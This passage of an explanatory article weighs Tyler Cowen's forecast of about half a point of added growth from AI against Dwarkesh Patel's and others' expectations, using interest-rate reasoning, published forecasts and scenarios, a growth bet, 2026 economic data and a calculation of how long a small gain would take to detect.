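Other limits would remain. In one of Patel's examples, mega-Sundar simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, would respond if Google bought eBay. A good simulation might save Google from a bad bid, but the commission would still take its usual time to review a real bid. The computers would need electricity, and courts would need a person or company to hold responsible when something went wrong. Patel also expects shareholders to find it harder to supervise managers who know far more than they do.

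Customers set another limit. Patel argues that a company needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good, and a firm that plans a thousand times faster still has to wait for people to try what it sells. It also needs people with money to spend. A reader of Steven Byrnes's post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* doubted that AIs could replace human consumers. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that AIs could spend money on large projects that their owners had chosen, such as curing cancer. That would keep demand up, but only if the owners wanted such projects enough to pay for them.

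Cowen recommended Patel's essay in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and called it "important throughout". He can admire the essay without changing his forecast, because AI firms could quickly replace slow competitors in software or consulting, where anyone may start a company, but would have a much harder time replacing a state university or a public hospital.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

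By December 2025, businesses still made little use of AI outside programming. Many people blamed slow diffusion, but Patel called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thought the models weren't good enough. He quoted Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join a new economy immediately and that AGI would be able to do the same. Patel argued that AGI should be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. An employer could also copy an AI that had already proved itself rather than take a chance on a stranger.

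Patel argued that today's models can't do this because they don't learn on the job. He described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job includes hundreds of such tasks, so training a model for each one would cost more than it saved. A person learns each task from a few comments. He thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

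The comparison with immigrants works well for a single office job but less well for medicine or law, where newcomers often need a local licence to practise. Most countries also limit how many immigrants they admit, partly because residents object, even when employers want to hire more. Cowen expects AI to meet similar resistance.

As further evidence, Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times too small. That overstates the gap. Two months later he put all human wages at more than $50 trillion, and a ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion. Anthropic alone had revenue of about $10 billion a year by the start of 2026, so the gap was less than 5,000 times even before counting its competitors.

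A gap in the thousands still fits Patel's view that the models were far from replacing office workers. But revenue is a poor measure of ability because it also depends on price, and Patel expects copies of an expert to cost pennies. If AIs did all the world's paid work for 1% of today's wages, their makers would earn about $500 billion a year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about diffusion in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can start using it at once, but large companies adopt it many months later than startups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their executives have to justify the cost and plan how thousands of developers will use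 it.

This is better evidence than total revenue because both groups of customers can buy the same model, so missing abilities can't easily explain why one group buys it so much later. Patel granted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. But a delay of months is much shorter than the 30 years Cowen expects slow institutions to survive.

Amodei thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most. He said he was limiting Anthropic's spending on data centres because of this uncertainty, since buying enough computing power for $1 trillion of sales and getting only $800 billion could bankrupt the company. He expected medicine to take longer, because each new drug has to be manufactured and approved by regulators. He said COVID vaccines took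 a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after a vaccine became available.

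## What do forecasts and economic data say so far?

Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI researchers on what the models will be able to do, economists on how quickly new technology spreads, and market prices as a summary of what investors believe. Two years later, there are many more forecasts and some data to compare them with.

### What market prices can show

Interest rates are the clearest market test of explosive growth. At 20% a year, people would be about six times richer in ten years. Anyone who expected that would have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and companies expecting huge returns would want to borrow too. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, would have to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning to argue that long-term real rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI. A textbook formula gives a sense of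 the scale:

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of spending per person, *ρ* measures people's impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 20% growth implies 21%.

The US government still borrows at single-digit rates, so bond investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon. But these rates are weak evidence for or against Cowen's own estimate of half a point of extra growth. In the formula, that would raise the real rate by only half a point, and government borrowing, central bank policy or the savings of an ageing population could easily obscure the increase. Investors may also be wrong, and Cowen gave no reason why bond traders should be more alert to strong AI than the economists he called asleep.

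Share prices are harder to interpret. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at 7,652.50 on 18 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026). That is about 30% higher than on the day of the interview. Faster growth should raise future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. Share prices can also rise because investors expect a few companies to take business from others, which would not increase total output.

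### Half a point among other forecasts

Some forecasters give the total growth rate, while others give only the growth AI adds. A forecast of "2.5%" can therefore mean growth half a point above the usual rate or more than double it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range for added growth over the next decade at 0.1% to 30% a year.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collects many of these forecasts and converts them to added growth. Two from 2023 are well above Cowen's: 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The 30% figure comes from a growth model by Epoch AI. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) say Epoch AI built the model to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. It also produced world growth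 of 23% for 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, so its results are better read as consequences of its assumptions than as predictions.

Cowen's figure is close to what most experts expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was total growth of 2.5% a year. Private forecasters and government agencies such as the Congressional Budget Office typically predict 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

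The same survey offers a way to apply Cowen's method, and the result is higher than his own. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists then expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. Someone who believed the more optimistic AI researchers about capability, and economists about everything else, should therefore expect AI to add at least 1.5 points, three times Cowen's figure. (Cowen could object that this scenario includes very capable robots, which he has not promised.)

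Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual total factor productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that they use the same formula and differ only in the numbers they put into it. Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can now affect are either worth little or still too hard to automate reliably.

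### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, sets out these inputs for three scenarios by the start of 2030: modest, substantial and extreme change. It attaches no probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks and people use it for a fifth of that work, so it reaches 4% of all tasks and raises productivity on them by about 35%. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of that work, and productivity on those tasks more than doubles.

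The gain in total factor productivity is roughly the product of three numbers: labour's share of income, which is 60%, the share of tasks that AI reaches, and the gain on each task (measured in logarithms). For the extreme scenario, this is:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 14%

Korinek and colleagues' full model gives 13.4%. Output rises more, by 32%, mainly because companies also build 56% more machinery, buildings and computers than they would have without AI.

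The same multiplication can describe the future Cowen expects, in which AI is excellent but people are slow to use it. Suppose AI can affect half of all tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only a fifth of those tasks, as in the modest one. If each use brings the modest gain, productivity is 1.8% higher by 2030, or about half a percentage point a year from mid-2026. With the extreme gain, it is 4.8% higher, or more than a point a year. Extra machinery would more than double the effect on output in both cases. So slow adoption alone doesn't bring the model's growth estimate down to Cowen's forecast. The gain from each use must also stay small, as Cowen argues when he says people will be the weakest part of an office that uses AI.

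The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics, and AI's contribution to research has little effect in them. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Growth can therefore reach 15%, at least briefly, without a feedback loop of AIs finding ideas that make more AIs. The net return on capital in that scenario is 8.3%, compared with 6.5% without AI. The rise is much smaller than the textbook formula predicts because Korinek and colleagues assume that investors will supply capital readily and don't model households' decisions to save. If they are right, calm interest rates are weaker evidence against fast growth than Cowen suggested.

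### A sceptical 4 to 5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", reject double-digit growth but expect far more than Cowen does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call total growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say this is not a forecast. They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich by then, and 16.6% would make them ten times as rich.

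Moll and Imas say five conditions must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to be fast and spread across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. AI also has to automate research so well that technology improves explosively.

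The second condition is another form of Cowen's cost disease. The last condition seems too strict, since Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any help from research. It is more defensible as a condition for sustained double-digit growth, because a country can't keep increasing its capital stock by half every few years without better technology.

The table puts these figures side by side. Where a forecaster gives only a total, the third column subtracts 2%.

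| Forecast or scenario | Total growth a year | Added growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | 2.5% | 0.5 points | Next 30 to 40 years |
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | 2.5% | 0.5 points | To 2030 and beyond |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.5 points | By 2050 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4 to 5% | 2 to 3 points | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 0.4 points | Year to start of 2030 |
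| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 3.4 points | Year to start of 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 13.4 points | Year to start of 2030 |

### Why argument hasn't settled it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 forecasters with excellent records and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The two groups then read each other's arguments, with prizes for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the AI experts' median was still 25% and the forecasters' had dropped to 2.5%. In a second study, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

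Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes from these studies that the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, for example, can produce either explosive growth or business as usual, depending on its assumptions. People therefore rely on prior beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

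Weak evidence can leave such a gap open even when both groups respond to it correctly. Suppose they see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics, who start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to 2 to 19, or about 10%. The other group, which starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, should move to 2 to 3, or 40%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to about 30. To reach even odds, the sceptics would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

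However, the division into two camps may be exaggerated. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more within each group than between groups, and the median AI employee expected the same 2.5% as the median economist. Cunningham's collection relies on published forecasts, and people who expect dramatic change are probably more likely to publish one. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Cunningham had thought they disagreed more about timing. Cowen and Patel also disagree mainly about the economic effects.

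Some of the people involved have bet money on how fast the economy will grow. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, Moll and his partner Andrew Ho win $60,000. The rise counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump isn't enough on its own. For example, if output fell by 10% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak.

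At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. Its members probably think the chance is higher, because money would be worth less to them if everyone had suddenly become rich. The August terms don't list Patel, but EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), summarising a post by the economist Arnold Kling, names Patel as a backer of the fast-growth side and gives larger stakes for Moll. Patel may therefore have joined later.

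### Growth in 2026 and the data-centre boom

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is fast, but it covers only three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That productivity growth is at the low end of its range over the past two years and slightly below the 2.3% average of the six decades after 1947.

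Spending on data centres can raise growth even if nobody becomes more productive by using AI. A company that builds a $10 billion data centre adds up to $10 billion to that year's output. To add to growth the following year, it has to spend more than $10 billion that year, because growth measures the change in output. EconoTimes repeats an estimate that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That is almost three times Cowen's half point, but he was forecasting a decades-long gain from using AI.

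Economists dispute how much this spending adds to growth. Many of the chips come from abroad, and the official accounts subtract imports when calculating output. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* nevertheless treats the idea that AI has contributed little to recent growth as a myth. AI also supports spending indirectly, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more when share prices rise. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, thought this effect had been larger than the data-centre spending and was even more fragile. A fall in share prices could therefore lower growth even while the technology kept improving.

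There is much less evidence of gains from using AI. Morningstar points out that American productivity began to improve well before most companies used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, compares two measures of productivity for late 2025. The usual measure rose at an annual rate of 1.8%. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, rose by only 0.2% over the year. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

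### Better models, similar productivity

AI's abilities have changed far more than the productivity figures have. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model succeeded on 41.3%.

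Sales have risen quickly too. By early May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $45 billion a year, more than four times its January rate, according to figures quoted in the forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. That revenue is still less than a thousandth of the world's wages. The post's discussion includes the caution that such growth could also occur in an investment bubble, or through narrow uses of AI that won't lead to AGI.

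A Census Bureau survey is a good measure of business adoption because it covers firms of all sizes across the economy. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025 and these firms had 32% of all employees. They estimate that people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could affect, because firms that have adopted it still use it for few tasks.

Cowen can point out that the best model became 16 times as successful at freelance work in 13 months while productivity growth stayed ordinary, which is what he would expect if people were the bottleneck. Patel can answer that an agent still can't replace a freelancer if it fails at three in five projects, because someone has to check everything it does. He argued in December 2025 that weak sales showed the models were weak. If that was right, the jump in sales suggests that customers respond within months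 when the models improve.

The adoption survey is a year old, and the productivity figures end in September, before the release of the model that scored 41.3%, so this evidence doesn't favour either Cowen or Patel. Cowen's explanation would be much more convincing if agents succeeded at nearly every project for several years and productivity growth still stayed near 2%.

### How long half a point would take to show

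Even perfect data on total output might not reveal a gain as small as Cowen's, because growth varies so much from year to year. Statisticians describe this variation with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. If annual growth has a standard deviation of *σ* points and each year is independent of the last, the average over *n* years has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. A rise of *d* points stands two standard errors above a known baseline, a common test for a real change, after:

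*n* = (2*σ* / *d*)² years

If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, a half-point rise takes 64 years to pass this test. The official figures for 1990 to 2024 have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which reduces the time to 46 years.

| Added growth | Years needed, *σ* = 1.7 | Years needed, *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (Cowen) | 46 | 64 |
| 1 point | 12 | 16 |
| 2.5 points (middle of Moll and Imas's range) | 2 | 3 |
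| 18 points (a jump to 20% growth) | 1 | 1 |

This assumes we know how fast the economy would have grown without AI, but nobody does. If economists estimated that rate from the 35 years to 2024, the estimate alone would be so uncertain that a half-point rise would never pass the test, however long they waited. An ageing workforce makes a rise from AI even harder to detect. If growth without AI slows from 2.0% to 1.7%, as official and private forecasts imply, a half-point boost from AI would raise total growth only to 2.2%.

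A single good year will therefore prove little. Elon Musk has guessed that AI will raise US growth to about 4% in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median projection is 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The 1.6-point gap is slightly less than one standard deviation, so growth could reach 4% by luck or because of another surge in data-centre construction.

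Larger effects would show up much sooner. Anton Korinek told reporters that we will learn in the next year or two how quickly AI improves, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity where people use it, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Anthropic's economists warned that other shocks could hide the early signs, and they expect their scenarios to diverge more sharply only towards 2030. In the substantial scenario, growth is 3.4 percentage points above normal by then, enough to pass the test in a single year. The modest scenario adds 0.4 points, which would take more than 70 years to detect.
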